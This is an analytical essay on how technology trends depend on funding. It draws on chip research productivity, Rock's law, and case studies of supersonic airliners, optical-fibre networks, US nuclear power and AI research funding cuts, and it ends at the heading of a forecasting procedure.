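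Progress in a technology depends on its effective inputs, meaning the resources that go into it, adjusted for how well its developers use them. For a computing project, these are the money spent, times the computing that a dollar buys, times the useful work that the developers get from each unit of computing. With $S$ for spending, $P$ for price-performance, $A$ for efficiency, and $g$ for the yearly change in each one's logarithm,

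$$E = S \times P \times A, \qquad g_E = g_S + g_P + g_A.$$

The Asterisk essay on chips similarly treats the computing used to train an AI model as the product of training time, the number of chips, their speed and their utilisation, which is the share of the time they spend calculating. Money buys chips and training time, while utilisation and better training methods count as efficiency. The essay put utilisation at 30% to 75% in 2023. It cannot exceed 100%, so a team at 50% can double it only once.

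In a hypothetical technology, spending grows by 0.30 a year on the logarithmic scale, price-performance by 0.30 and efficiency by 0.20. Effective inputs therefore grow by 0.80 a year and double every ten months. If spending stops growing, effective inputs at first grow by 0.50 a year and double every seventeen months. But price-performance and efficiency also depend on spending, because sales give manufacturers production experience and budgets fund research.

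To see how quickly they slow, suppose that the growth of efficiency is proportional to research effort $R$, and that each gain makes the next one harder:

$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} = aRA^{-\beta}$$

Here $a$ is a constant and $\beta$ measures how quickly the work gets harder. If research effort grows at a rate $g$, efficiency can grow steadily at $g/\beta$, because the extra researchers exactly offset the extra difficulty. If research effort then stops growing, the growth of efficiency $t$ years later is

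$$\frac{g/\beta}{1+gt}.$$

Wright's law gives the same divisor, $1+gt$, for price-performance. Flat spending still buys more units each year as they get cheaper, but cumulative production grows by a smaller percentage each year. The faster spending grew before it flattened, the sooner growth in the other two parts slows. If $g$ is 0.30, they grow at 40% of their old rate after five years and 25% after ten.

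| Over the ten years after spending could have gone flat | Growth in effective inputs |
|---|---|
| Spending keeps rising | about 3,000-fold |
| Spending goes flat, the other two parts keep their pace | about 150-fold |
| Spending goes flat, the other two parts fade | about 10-fold |

The last row is the severe case because it assumes that all improvement comes from production experience and the technology's own research budget. Data from American production in the Second World War suggested that about half of the fall in costs came with time alone. If half of each part continued regardless, effective inputs would grow about 40-fold.

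### The research behind Moore's law

Chips provide the best-known estimate of how much harder the work gets. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, split growth into two factors:

$$\text{growth rate} = \text{research productivity} \times \text{number of researchers}$$

For the growth rate, they assumed that the number of transistors on a chip had doubled every two years since 1971, a constant drift of 0.35. To estimate the number of researchers, they divided the total research spending of 30 semiconductor firms and 11 equipment makers by the average earnings of male college graduates. The result is the number of skilled people the money could have hired.

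That number rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014. Since the growth rate stayed the same, research productivity must have fallen 18-fold, or by 6.8% a year. Any recent slowing of Moore's law would make the fall larger.

The estimated rise in research effort depends on which research counts. Much of a chip company's research has nothing to do with packing transistors more densely, and semiconductor patents fell from 75% of Intel's patents in 1970 to 8% in 2010. When Bloom and colleagues weighted each firm's research spending by the share of its patents that were for semiconductors, the estimate fell to 8-fold. Another reasonable method gave 26-fold. Counting Intel alone gave almost 350-fold, but that mostly reflects the growth of one firm, since Intel was new in 1971 and did only 0.4% of the industry's research.

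Missing data from the early years would also exaggerate the rise. Bloom and colleagues acknowledge this risk and included early firms such as Fairchild to reduce it. Missing data could explain all of even the 8-fold rise only if they had missed seven eighths of the research done in 1971. Large numbers of researchers may also duplicate one another's work, so that doubling their number less than doubles the useful output. Even if this halved the growth rate of effective research effort, that effort would still have risen about fourfold instead of 18-fold.

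A more basic objection is that the measured fall in research productivity depends on the unit of progress. In *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*, Guzey, Rischel and colleagues point out that the 18-fold fall comes from assuming that each idea raises the number of transistors by a fixed percentage. If each idea added a fixed number of transistors instead, the same data would show research productivity rising 64,197-fold. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* suggests it is unsurprising that doubling the density of a chip takes 25 times as many researchers once chips are 32 million times as dense.

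Bloom and colleagues had largely conceded the point about definitions. They call their definition a convenient one and write that a more accurate title might ask whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve. Forecasters need to answer the same question, because a growth trend is by definition a constant percentage rate. The objection weakens the claim that scientists are running out of ideas, but the estimate still shows how much investment it took to keep growth exponential.

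*Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026) measured ideas directly by counting American firms' patents over 45 years. Patents per unit of research input rose on average, but firms' growth declined after accounting for their patents. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* reports that the number of breakthrough patents per research dollar, meaning patents that differ from earlier ones and resemble later ones, had tripled since 1977. It suggests that the problem is getting inventions into use. If farmers don't buy better seeds, for example, crop yields stagnate however good the research is.

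This seriously challenges conclusions about the whole economy. It matters less for chips, because a denser chip counts as progress as soon as a manufacturer sells it, even if it does little to raise its buyers' productivity. The number of patents per dollar could also rise while each patent adds less to density.

The estimate can't show what would have happened with a fixed research budget, because the data include no such period. Bloom and colleagues suggest that research productivity may have fallen so fast because the industry expanded its research so fast and used up the easier improvements. If so, the $1+gt$ rule applies with $g$ at 0.068, and freezing research effort would have halved the drift after about 15 years. If research productivity instead fell with time regardless of research effort, the drift would have halved after about ten. Either way, good progress would have continued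 for several years after the freeze, and a forecaster could easily have taken this as proof that the trend did not depend on rising investment.

### The funding condition

Investors will pay for the next generation of a technology only if they expect it to earn back its cost, plus what the same money could have earned elsewhere at similar risk. That second amount is the cost of capital. If a generation costs $C$ and should bring in extra profits of $\pi_t$ in year $t$ (before subtracting $C$), and the cost of capital is $r$ a year, the condition is

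$$\sum_t \frac{E(\pi_t)}{(1+r)^t} \ge C.$$

A trend can meet this condition for a long time and then fail it. Suppose that each generation costs twice as much as the last, that the revenue from each is 1.5 times that of the last, and that the cost starts at 10% of revenue:

| Further generation | Cost | Revenue | Cost as a share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10 | 100 | 10% |
| 1 | 20 | 150 | 13% |
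| 2 | 40 | 225 | 18% |
| 3 | 80 | 338 | 24% |
| 4 | 160 | 506 | 32% |
| 5 | 320 | 759 | 42% |
| 6 | 640 | 1,139 | 56% |
| 7 | 1,280 | 1,709 | 75% |
| 8 | 2,560 | 2,563 | 100% |

The share grows by a third with each generation, passes 30% at the fourth further generation and reaches 100% at the eighth. Investors would stop well before the eighth, because revenue also has to cover running costs and the cost of capital. Suppose running costs take 55% of revenue and investors wait a little over four years, on average, to get their money back. At a cost of capital of 10% a year, they need about $1.50 back for every dollar invested, so they can spend at most 30% of revenue (0.45 divided by 1.5) on building a generation.

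The third further generation would then return about 16% a year and the fourth only 8.7%. The fourth would still make a profit, and its revenue would be 50% higher than the third's, but investors would do better to put their money elsewhere.

If costs multiply by $c$ and revenue by $q$ with each generation, the number of generations before the cost rises from a share $s_0$ of revenue to a limit $s^*$ is

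$$n = \frac{\ln(s^*/s_0)}{\ln(c/q)}.$$

Revenue growth matters far more than the initial share. Halving that share to 5% delays the limit by only 2.4 generations. If revenue grew by a factor of 1.8 per generation instead of 1.5, the share would first pass 30% at the eleventh generation. With a factor of 1.2, it would pass 30% at the third. Predicting how long such a trend can last therefore requires forecasting sales as well as performance.

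### Rock's law and the shrinking number of chip makers

Rock's law says that the cost of a chip factory doubles every four years. Gordon Moore attributed it to Arthur Rock, a member of Intel's board, according to Conversable Economist's *Semiconductors, Moore's Law and Rock's Law* (2025). *From Moore's Law to Market Rivalry*, a white paper from the policy institute ICLE, puts the cost of a leading plant at a few million dollars in the late 1960s, the low billions by the early 2000s, and $10 billion to $20 billion or more today. One of the newest lithography machines, which print the circuit patterns, costs over $400 million.

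Rock's law describes the first decades better than the later ones. In those first decades, the cost of a leading plant rose from a few million dollars to a few billion, which is about ten doublings, or one every three and a half years. Thompson and Spanuth (2021), in *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology*, found that the cost had risen by 11% a year over 25 years, doubling every 6.6 years. With the cost of developing the manufacturing process included, the increase was 13% a year.

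By the mid-1990s, some observers expected these costs to end Moore's law. *Limits of Computing*, a magazine column from that time, reports a growing belief that the price of new plants would flatten the curve before technical obstacles did. But the pace of new chip generations was about to increase. The forecast overlooked how much more each plant could produce. Flamm (2018), in *Measuring Moore's Law*, breaks the cost down as follows:

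$$\text{cost per transistor} = \text{cost per area of silicon} \times \text{area per transistor}$$

Each generation roughly halved the area of a transistor. The cost of processing a given area of silicon rose only slowly, because manufacturers periodically moved to larger wafers (the discs from which they cut chips). Transistors therefore became about 21% cheaper each year when a new generation came every three years, and 29% cheaper when one came every two years. These rates held only while manufacturers kept moving to larger wafers. The last increase in wafer size came around 2002, and the next, which Intel had expected for its 2012 generation, did not happen.

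When transistors get cheaper, chipmakers must sell more of them to pay for a plant. If the price halves every three years, they must sell twice as many every three years just to keep revenue level. Unit sales grew faster than that, but revenue still grew more slowly than costs. Thompson and Spanuth estimate that the chip market grew 5% a year between 1996 and 2016, while fixed costs grew 13% a year. At those rates, the cost of a new generation doubles relative to the market about every nine years.

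The remaining companies made up the difference by gaining market share as others dropped out. The number with a leading-edge plant fell from 25 in 2002–2003 to 4 in 2014–2016. If all had been the same size, each company's share of the market would have risen from 4% to 25%, growing by about 14% a year. Together with the growth of the market, this was enough for the survivors to cover their rising costs. Intel gained less because it already had a large share. Many companies that gave up their plants still design chips and pay specialist manufacturers such as TSMC, which can spread the cost of a plant over many customers, to make them.

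This solution can't work indefinitely. Thompson and Spanuth calculated that, on current trends, the industry could support only one leading-edge maker by sometime between 2026 and 2032, and that a single plant would then cost as much as the whole industry earned in a year. They meant this to show that the trends could not continue, and the trends did change. In 2025 Intel, Samsung and TSMC were all still building advanced plants. At the old rates, going from three makers to one would cover the gap between costs and revenue for only another 15 years.

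Unlike in the worked example, chip firms' investment has not taken a steadily larger share of their revenue. ICLE reports that research and capital spending by American chip firms rose from about $28 billion in 2001 to $119.5 billion in 2024, but stayed near 30% of sales. TSMC's capital spending has mostly been between 30% and 50% of its revenue since 2009. This is weak evidence that the pressure has gone, because the share would also stay steady if firms built as much as their revenue allowed and put off the rest.

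### Why a small disappointment can cut investment sharply

A company can't build part of a chip generation, so near the investment threshold a small change in forecast revenue determines whether investors fund all of it or none. In the worked example, the fourth further generation would have cost 160, and investors declined to fund it because that was 32% of forecast revenue, above the threshold of 30%. They would have funded it if the revenue forecast had been 6% higher. With 25 makers, total investment would fall gradually because some would be above the threshold and others below it, but with three, one cancelled plant is a large part of the total.

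Investment also depends on expected growth, which can change much faster than sales do. A manufacturer whose plants are full builds new ones to meet additional demand. If it expected sales to grow by 20% a year and now expects 10%, it needs only half as many new plants, even though it will still sell more every year. Share prices exaggerate the effect. If a company's profits $\pi$ will grow at a rate $g$ for ever and investors require a return of $r$, a standard formula values the company at

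$$V = \frac{\pi}{r-g}.$$

With $r$ at 10%, lowering the growth forecast from 7% to 6% reduces the value from 33 times annual profits to 25 times, a fall of a quarter. A company that pays for its plants by selling shares can then raise much less, although its current profits haven't changed.

Slower progress also lowers the next forecast. Thompson and Spanuth describe a cycle in which progress slows, fewer people buy, and the next improvement becomes harder to finance. Performance per dollar in general-purpose processors once improved by 48% a year, but by only 8% a year from 2008 to 2013. Intel's chief executive said in 2016 that people were replacing their computers every five or six years instead of every four. With the same number of users, that change alone cuts yearly sales by about a quarter.

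Slower progress in a technology also makes its alternatives more attractive. Suppose a specialised chip runs a program twice as fast as a general-purpose processor. If general-purpose processors get 48% faster each year, they catch up in less than two years, but at 8% they take nine. Thompson and Spanuth estimate that a manufacturer once had to make about a million specialised chips to justify designing them, and that the slowdown reduced this number to 81,000.

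How far the cycle goes depends on the strength of the feedback. Suppose that a 1% shortfall in performance costs enough sales to make the next generation fall short by a further $k$ percent, and so on. The total shortfall, in percent, is

$$1+k+k^2+\dots = \frac{1}{1-k}.$$

The original shortfall doubles if $k$ is 0.5 and grows fivefold if $k$ is 0.8. If $k$ is 1 or more, each round of decline causes another at least as large, until something outside the cycle stops it.

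The feedback was weaker in chips for two reasons. First, buyers who moved to specialised processors still bought chips made in the same advanced plants, so manufacturers kept much of the revenue lost on general-purpose processors. Creative Strategies' *Foundry Economics in the AI Age*, an industry analysis, argues that AI later brought in buyers willing to pay extra for the newest chips even though transistors were no longer getting cheaper. Second, a manufacturer that skips a generation may lose its existing customers. ICLE writes that a firm that falls behind once can lose customers for years. Each firm therefore has a reason to keep investing even when the industry as a whole would earn more by slowing down. This rivalry can prolong a trend, but it also lets low returns build up unnoticed.

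### How a shared forecast kept chips on schedule

Expectations can also support a trend. A new chip generation needs new lithography machines, materials, design software and measuring equipment at the same time, and a supplier that is ready early earns nothing until the others are ready too. Suppose a generation depends on ten suppliers, and each thinks the other nine each have an independent 90% chance of being on time. By its estimate, the chance that all nine will be on time is only 0.9⁹, or 39%, which may be too low to justify its own investment. If a published schedule raises its confidence in each of the others to 99%, that chance rises to 91%, and investing now makes sense for every supplier even though the technology hasn't changed.

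The semiconductor industry wrote such schedules, called roadmaps. Flamm recounts that new generations arrived about every three years from the 1970s to the mid-1990s. In the early 1990s SEMATECH, an American research consortium, sponsored a roadmap meant to speed them up, and by the middle of the decade it was becoming international. Generations then arrived about every two years until 2014.

Flamm credits the roadmaps with the faster pace, though competition probably contributed. In 1991 Intel was about three years behind the leading memory makers in manufacturing, and it had begun moving to a new generation every two years to catch up, which it did in 1997. Nobody can separate the effects of the roadmaps and competition without a second industry that had the same rivalry but no roadmap.

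A shared forecast can also lead companies to build too much capacity. The National Academies' *Measuring and Sustaining the New Economy* (2002) describes how semiconductor sales roughly tripled during four years of flat prices in the 1990s. Overcapacity followed, prices collapsed between 1995 and 1996, and total sales fell by about 10%. New chip generations were starting to arrive faster at the time, so a forecaster who took the fall in sales as the end of the trend would have been wrong.

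A roadmap also can't supply a method that doesn't work yet. The hard disk industry's roadmap, for example, did not make heat-assisted recording arrive on time. In chips, Intel and others reportedly withdrew from the international roadmap around 2012. According to Thompson and Spanuth, the roadmap's final report accepted that shrinking transistors should no longer set the design requirements for every kind of chip. The two-year pace of new chip generations ended in 2014, and by 2018 the gap between Intel's generations was approaching four years. The loss of a common schedule may have slowed the industry, or companies may have left because they no longer expected to keep to it.

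## Four cases in which expected returns fell

Chip makers always found the money for another generation of chips, so we can't learn from their history what happens when funding runs out. Investors or governments did cut their investment in supersonic airliners, optical-fibre networks, American nuclear power and, twice, AI research. In each case people had expected the technology to keep improving, and then the expected return fell within a few years.

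### Supersonic airliners

Airliners tripled their cruising speed in 22 years, from about 190 miles an hour for the Douglas DC-3 in 1936 to about 570 for the Boeing 707 in 1958. That is a drift of 0.05, or a doubling every 14 years. Manufacturers had turned military advances directly into passenger jets, and people in aviation felt a supersonic airliner was the next step, as Bell describes in *Congress and the supersonic transport, 1960-1971* (1974). In the early 1960s the US government agreed to pay up to $750 million towards one, meant to cover three quarters of the cost. Boeing's design had 250 seats and would have flown at nearly three times the speed of sound.

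By 1971, 26 airlines had ordered 122 of the aircraft, according to HistoryNet, but in March the Senate voted 51 to 46 to stop the funding. *Supersonic flight*, a newspaper article from that month, put the spending so far at $860 million and the final bill at about $1.1 billion once the government had settled its contracts. When the Senate debated the project again in May, supporters argued that it was foolish to cancel after spending $1 billion. But the funding condition compares future profits only with the remaining cost, not with money already spent. According to Gizmodo, it would have cost at least another $500 million just to get two prototypes into the air, before Boeing had built any aircraft it could sell.

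Environmental groups got much of the credit for the cancellation, though HistoryNet reports that the Senate debated mostly whether the aircraft made economic sense. The two issues overlapped. A supersonic aircraft makes a loud shock wave along the ground beneath it, and if governments banned supersonic flights over land because of the noise, airlines could use the aircraft only on ocean routes. The United States did not impose such a ban until 1973, so any effect on the expected return at the time of the 1971 vote would have come from the prospect of one.

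Concorde suggests that continued spending on development would not have been enough to keep the trend going. In 1962 Britain and France expected its development to cost between £150 million and £170 million, but they had spent more than £1 billion by the time it entered service in 1976. Inflation accounts for part of the increase. Concorde flew at about 1,350 miles an hour, very close to the 1,400 that the old trend gives for 1976. But Pan American and TWA had let their options to buy it lapse in 1973, and only the British and French national airlines bought it. They flew 14 of them until 2003, and nobody built a successor.

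The main obstacle was the physics of supersonic flight. In level flight the wings must produce lift equal to the aircraft's weight, and the engines must produce thrust equal to the drag:

$$\text{thrust} = \frac{\text{weight}}{\text{lift-to-drag ratio}}$$

The lift-to-drag ratio was about 7 for Concorde at cruising speed and about 17 for a Boeing 747, so each tonne of Concorde needed about 2.4 times as much thrust. Concorde also weighed about twice as much per passenger. Its engines were unusually efficient at high speed, which partly offset these disadvantages, but it still burned several times as much fuel per passenger. Oil prices roughly quadrupled in 1973 and 1974, which made the extra fuel much more expensive.

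Airliner speed has stalled, and airliners today fly at about the speed of the 707. The old trend would have brought them to about 17,000 miles an hour by 2026, close to the speed of a satellite in low orbit, so it had to end at some point whatever the Senate decided. Military aircraft, which don't depend on ticket sales, stopped getting faster at about the same time. The Lockheed SR-71 spy plane set a record of 2,193 miles an hour in 1976 that still stands for crewed jets. Meanwhile, progress reset to another measure. Engineers have cut the fuel that new airliners burn per passenger by nearly half since the late 1960s.

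### Optical-fibre networks after 2000

An optical fibre carries data as pulses of laser light. In the 1990s engineers learned to send many wavelengths through one fibre and to boost them all with a single amplifier. Alferness, in *The Evolution of Optical Communications Networks since 1990*, puts the capacity of a commercial fibre at about 1 gigabit per second at the start of the decade. In the mid-1990s the first eight-wavelength systems carried 20 gigabits per second. Commercial systems then doubled their capacity every year for about five years, according to Winzer, a fibre-optics researcher at Bell Labs.

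Internet traffic was roughly doubling every year, but investors expected it to grow even faster. An industry official quoted by the Richmond Fed, a regional branch of the US central bank, recalled companies citing statistics that the internet was doubling every 90 days. *Growth in the "New Economy"* records that the writer George Gilder proposed a law under which total bandwidth would triple every year for 25 years, growing by a factor of about 850 billion.

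Odlyzko, in *What caused the telecom crash*, identifies a second mistake, which was to apply the internet's growth rate to the whole network. At the end of 1997 the internet used only 10% of the bandwidth of American long-distance networks and was growing by 100% a year. Private data lines used 45% and were growing by 40%, and voice calls used the other 45% and were growing by 10%. At those rates, total demand four years later would be

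$$0.10\times 2^4 + 0.45\times 1.4^4 + 0.45\times 1.1^4 = 1.60+1.73+0.66 \approx 4.0$$

times as large, which is also the growth that Odlyzko reports. Over the same four years, companies laid enough cable to increase the length of long-distance fibre fivefold, and better equipment raised the capacity of each fibre about a hundredfold. Potential capacity therefore grew about 500-fold. If internet traffic had doubled every four months, it would have grown 4,096-fold, and total demand would have grown about 410-fold. The companies had built roughly the right network for the wrong forecast.

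The price of a ten-year contract for a line carrying nearly 600 calls fell from $12 million in 1999 to $1.8 million, according to Deseret News' *Economy's slump idles 95% of fiber-optic lines*. Lease prices on long-distance routes fell by an average of 70% over two years, according to a TeleGeography study that Light Reading cites. If the volume sold only doubled in those two years, as total demand did on average, revenue would have fallen by 40% while the debts stayed the same.

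Investment then fell. Compound Semiconductor's *RHK Sees Rebound In North American Service Provider Capital Expenditures In 2003* (2001) puts capital spending by North American wireline carriers at $92 billion in 2000 and about $66 billion in 2001, with a forecast of $53 billion for 2002. The size of the first drop is uncertain, because Lightwave's *Surviving the crunch in capital expenditures* puts carriers' spending in 2001 at $77 billion. The Lightwave article also explains that spending didn't stop sooner because carriers had signed construction contracts for two or three years. Noam (2006) writes that capital investment fell by half, that research and development withered, and that the industry stabilised only in 2004. Customers hardly noticed the decline, and Odlyzko found that total revenue from telecommunications services was still rising and that the real crash was among the suppliers.

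#### How much fibre was idle

Estimates of unused capacity vary widely. The Dallas Fed reports that usage of the long-distance backbone was below 3% in April 2001, down from 15% in 1988. Laser Focus World's *An unsolved mystery* estimates usage at 5% to 15% of the internet backbone's fully provisioned capacity. Lightwave's *Is too much fiber not enough?* explains that people were confusing average bandwidth use with the number of unused fibres and the number of empty equipment slots. If 5% of the fibres in a cable are in use and each carries 10% of its possible wavelengths, the cable carries only 0.5% of what it could, even when those wavelengths are full.

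Companies installed much of this spare capacity in case they needed it later, because digging costs far more than the fiber itself. The Seattle Times' *Fiber-optic lines languish under scarred city streets* (2002) reports that a few hundred feet of line from the street to a building in Seattle could cost $200,000. The cost of these connections was also one reason demand was weak. According to the Dallas Fed, companies spent billions on links between cities but little on the last stretch to homes and offices, partly because of regulatory obstacles. Many potential customers had no connection fast enough to use the new capacity.

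#### What the technology did next

| Measure | Before the crash | After the crash |
|---|---|---|
| Capital spending, North American wireline carriers | $92 billion (2000) | $53 billion (forecast for 2002) |
| Installed fibre, worldwide | up 30% a year | up 15% a year |
| Capacity of one fibre in service | up about 100% a year | up about 26% a year |
| US network traffic | up about 41% a year | up about 60% a year |

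Traffic grew faster after the crash than before it. *Challenges and Evolution of Optical Transport Networks* (2010) puts traffic growth at close to 60% a year over the previous ten years. The internet's rising share of traffic explains the acceleration. On Odlyzko's figures, that share would have risen from 10% to 40% by the end of 2001, and with that mix the same three growth rates give 59% a year for total traffic. The crash therefore did not visibly hurt demand, which carriers could meet with capacity that investors had already paid for.

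The surplus lasted about a decade. Potential capacity had grown 125 times as much as demand, and traffic growing by 60% a year takes $\ln 125/\ln 1.6$, or about ten years, to catch up. *Scaling Optical Communications for the Next Decade and Beyond* (Tkach, 2010) reports that the systems installed early in the decade were then filling up. The estimate matches this report partly by luck, since much of the potential capacity needed extra equipment before anyone could use it.

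The late 1990s were exceptional, so the drop in the third row seems to be a return to the earlier trend rather than a break in it. *Capacity Trends and Limits of Optical Communication Networks* (Essiambre and Tkach, 2012) reports that the capacity of a fibre rose 10,000-fold in three decades but only tenfold in the last of them, which implies a 1,000-fold increase in the first two. If five boom years contributed a factor of 32, the other fifteen contributed a factor of 31, or 26% a year. Tenfold growth in a decade is also 26% a year, so capacity grew as fast after the crash as before the boom. This calculation combines round numbers from two sources, but it suggests that a forecaster who extrapolated from the boom made the same error as those who extrapolated from the fastest years of growth in hard disk density.

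Growth in laboratory records for fibre capacity slowed for much of the 2000s. Researchers first sent 1 terabit (1,000 gigabits) per second through a fibre in 1996 and reached about 11 terabits in 2001, an increase of more than 60% a year. By the late 2000s the record was only about 25 terabits, so growth had fallen to between 10% and 15% a year. In 2011 the record jumped to about 100 terabits. Alferness's average of a hundredfold every ten years, taken over three decades of such experiments, does not show this slowdown.

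Lack of money and interest probably caused most of the slowdown. According to Tkach, investment in long-distance transmission fell largely because existing systems had so much capacity that each could carry about as much as the whole network's traffic. Nobody would have bought the extra capacity that a better laboratory record promised. *Capacity Demand and Technology Challenges for Lightwave Systems* (2006) called for an urgent revival of basic research, which implies that the research had lapsed.

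A physical limit was also approaching. The number of bits per second that a signal can carry in each hertz of bandwidth is at most

$$\log_2(1+\text{SNR}),$$

where SNR is the ratio of signal power to noise power. Winzer takes a typical ratio of 25 decibels, or about 316, which allows 8.3 bits. Doubling that requires a ratio of about 100,000. He calculates that the fibre would have to lose only 0.0005 decibels per kilometre, when the best fibre loses just under 0.15. *Optical Networking Beyond WDM* (2012) attributes a marked slowdown in capacity research to experiments nearing this limit. That explains the difficulties of the 2010s better than the slow spell after 2001, when records were still well below the limit and later rose ninefold.

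Coherent detection, an old method, ended the slow spell. It measures the whole light wave instead of only its brightness, so each pulse can carry more bits. According to Optics & Photonics News' *Scaling Optical Fiber Networks*, engineers studied it heavily in the 1980s, abandoned it when optical amplifiers arrived, and revived it in the 2000s once digital chips were fast enough to process the signal. The chip industry had paid to develop those chips. By 2013 suppliers were selling systems that could carry nearly 20 terabits per second on one fibre, about as much as the entire US network had carried in 2010.

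### Nuclear power in the United States

Nuclear power is a different kind of case, because its costs were rising before the money left. Farmer and Lafond cite work by Cooper which found that cost forecasts were too low by a factor of about three for several decades. Government data on 75 reactors that utilities began building between 1966 and 1977, which the Congressional Budget Office reproduced in *Nuclear Power's Role in Generating Electricity* (2008), show how the error grew. The figures exclude interest and are in 1982 dollars per kilowatt of capacity:

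| Construction began | Estimated cost | Actual cost | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1966–1967 | $612 | $1,279 | 2.1 |
| 1970–1971 | $829 | $2,889 | 3.5 |
| 1974–1975 | $1,263 | $4,817 | 3.8 |
| All 75 reactors | $938 | $2,959 | 3.2 |

Utilities doubled their estimates of reactor costs in eight years, so they were learning from experience, but actual costs nearly quadrupled. A reactor took so long to build that utilities found out its final cost too late to correct their estimates for the next several reactors.

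Delay also made reactors more expensive to finance. If a utility spreads its spending evenly over $T$ years and pays interest at a rate $r$, the cost on completion rises by a factor of

$$\frac{e^{rT}-1}{rT}.$$

Six years at 5% interest add 17%. Twelve years at 12%, which was not unusual by the early 1980s, add 124%.

Utilities also needed fewer reactors. American demand for electricity had grown by about 7% a year for decades, doubling every ten years, but growth slowed to between 2% and 3% after the oil crisis of 1973. A utility that had planned for ten more years of 7% growth expected its sales to double, but at 2.5% they would rise by only 28%. Utilities eventually cancelled more than a hundred reactors, including every one they ordered between 1974 and 1978.

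Orders had begun to decline before the accident at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979. Stricter safety rules had begun to raise costs earlier in the decade, and the accident led to more rules. Their effect on costs is hard to separate from the effects of poor management and of often starting construction before the design was complete. Physical limits explain little of the increase. In South Korea, where one state-owned utility built the same few designs repeatedly, reported construction costs fell.

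The supply of nuclear electricity kept growing long after the orders stopped, from about 250 billion kilowatt-hours in 1980 to about 750 billion in 2000. Until about 1990, most of the increase came from reactors that were already under construction. During the 1990s total capacity hardly changed, but output rose by another 30% because operators ran their reactors for more of the year, raising output from about 66% of the maximum possible to 88%. There was a limit to that improvement, and output has been roughly flat since. For twenty years, the amount of electricity produced gave little sign of the funding collapse.

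Two reactors that opened in Georgia in 2023 and 2024 cost more than twice their original estimate. The long pause in construction may have contributed, since few American engineers had built a reactor before. But costs had risen just as persistently when utilities were building dozens at a time, so lost production experience can't be the main explanation. Nuclear power lost its funding because it was not improving, so we can learn little from it about how losing funding affects a technology that is still improving.

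### AI research in the 1970s and late 1980s

Governments paid for most early AI research, hoping for practical results such as automatic translation. In 1966 a committee of American scientists concluded that machine translation was slower, less accurate and more expensive than human translation, and funding for it largely ended. From 1970 the US Congress required military research to have a direct military purpose, and the Defense Department's research agency, the largest funder of AI, moved away from open-ended grants. In Britain, the mathematician James Lighthill reported in 1973 that AI had failed to deliver what its researchers had promised, and support shrank to a few universities.

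Private investors also began funding AI in the early 1980s. Companies built expert systems, which applied rules supplied by specialists, and often ran them on costly computers designed for Lisp, the main AI programming language. In 1987 the market for those computers collapsed. Rapid progress in ordinary chips had allowed cheaper general-purpose workstations to catch up, which destroyed the return on the specialised machines. Expert systems also proved expensive to maintain, and the US military cut its AI programme at about the same time.

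One measure of what happened next is the amount of computing used to train AI systems. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) estimated that it doubled about every 21 months between 1952 and 2010, a drift of 0.39. Chips whose price-performance doubled every two years would account for 0.35 of the 0.39, leaving 0.04 for larger budgets and all other causes. So about nine tenths of the trend would have remained even if spending on each system had stopped growing.

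These data can rule out a permanent stall but not a delay of a few years. They cover 19 systems over 58 years, about one every three years. If growth had stopped for five years and then resumed at its old rate, later systems would have used about a seventh of the computing that the original trend implied. The estimates scatter so widely around the trend line that a gap of this size wouldn't stand out.

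More computing does not guarantee better systems. Chess ratings measure performance directly, and they cover both funding cuts. The best programs were rated about 1,500 in 1967, comparable to an ordinary club player. They passed 2,200, the American standard for a master, in 1983 and reached about 2,550 in 1989. Ratings rose roughly 45 points a year across the first cut and nearly 60 a year around the second. Faster computers helped because a chess program can use extra speed directly to search more moves ahead.

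Chess is a favourable example for the same reason. Faster chips did much less for translation programs and expert systems, which depended on people writing rules. When funding paid for fewer salaries, less of that work got done. The cuts probably delayed some lines of research by years, and trends in computing or chess ratings would not show the delay.

### Does a loss of funding halt growth?

None of the four cases shows a steadily improving trend that stopped because funding fell. Airliner speeds stopped rising, but this also happened in the countries that kept spending. Nuclear construction stopped, but its costs had never followed a downward trend. Fibre networks and AI kept improving with inputs that others had paid for. Carriers used up the surplus fibre left by bankrupt investors, and AI researchers bought chips that had become cheaper because businesses wanted them for other purposes.

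The telecommunications crash is the best test of the four, because investors withdrew for a reason that had little to do with the technology. They had misjudged traffic, but the equipment worked as well as anyone had hoped. In the other cases, technical trouble both lowered the expected return and slowed progress directly, so the effect of lost funding is hard to separate. In fibre, laboratory progress fell from over 60% a year to between 10% and 15% for six years or more, then recovered. That supports a weaker version of the claim, that a loss of funding slows progress for several years. Even this case doesn't isolate the effect of funding, because the surplus capacity that ruined investors also removed the need for faster systems.

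The cases suggest two conditions under which a fall in expected returns does less harm to a technology. The first is that other industries pay for its main input, as they did for AI in the 1970s. Supersonic airliners lacked this support because nobody else needed a large passenger aircraft that could fly at twice the speed of sound. The second is that users can add improvements in small amounts. A carrier could light one more wavelength on an existing fibre for a modest sum, but a supersonic airliner is useless until it is finished, so a single Senate vote ended the American programme. Four cases are too few to establish either condition, though the contrast between chips and hard disks fits the first.

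### Why famous failures exaggerate the danger

These cases are well known because something went badly wrong in each. Few people write the history of a technology that lost its funding and kept improving, because the story is dull. Suppose that 100 technologies lose their funding, and 30 stall while 70 keep improving. If historians write about half of the stalls but only a tenth of the others, the published record contains 15 technologies that stalled and 7 that kept improving. A reader would conclude that losing funding leads to a stall 68% of the time, when the true figure is 30%.

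Such a list leaves out the chip industry's slump of the mid-1990s, which few people now remember as a crisis because new generations of chips kept arriving.

A second bias comes from the choice of dates. Histories of a crash usually start at the height of the boom, when growth was unusually fast, so growth afterwards looks slow even if it has only returned to normal. Measured from the boom, growth in the capacity of fibres in service fell from 100% a year to 26%, but it was no slower than before the boom.

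Farmer and Lafond studied 53 technologies that were not chosen for being famous disasters, and concluded that breaks in trend happen but are not large and common enough to make forecasting useless. But their sample leaves out technologies that failed to improve, so it understates the risk of a stall, which a list of disasters would overstate. Neither kind of list records when each technology gained or lost funding, which is needed to estimate how often a loss of funding leads to a stall.

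## How to build a forecast that allows for steps, limits and loss of funding

Nobody knows how often a technology stalls after losing its funding, but a forecast that ignores the possibility gives it a probability of zero. A better forecast includes an explicit guess at that probability and shows how much the result depends on it.

### The procedure

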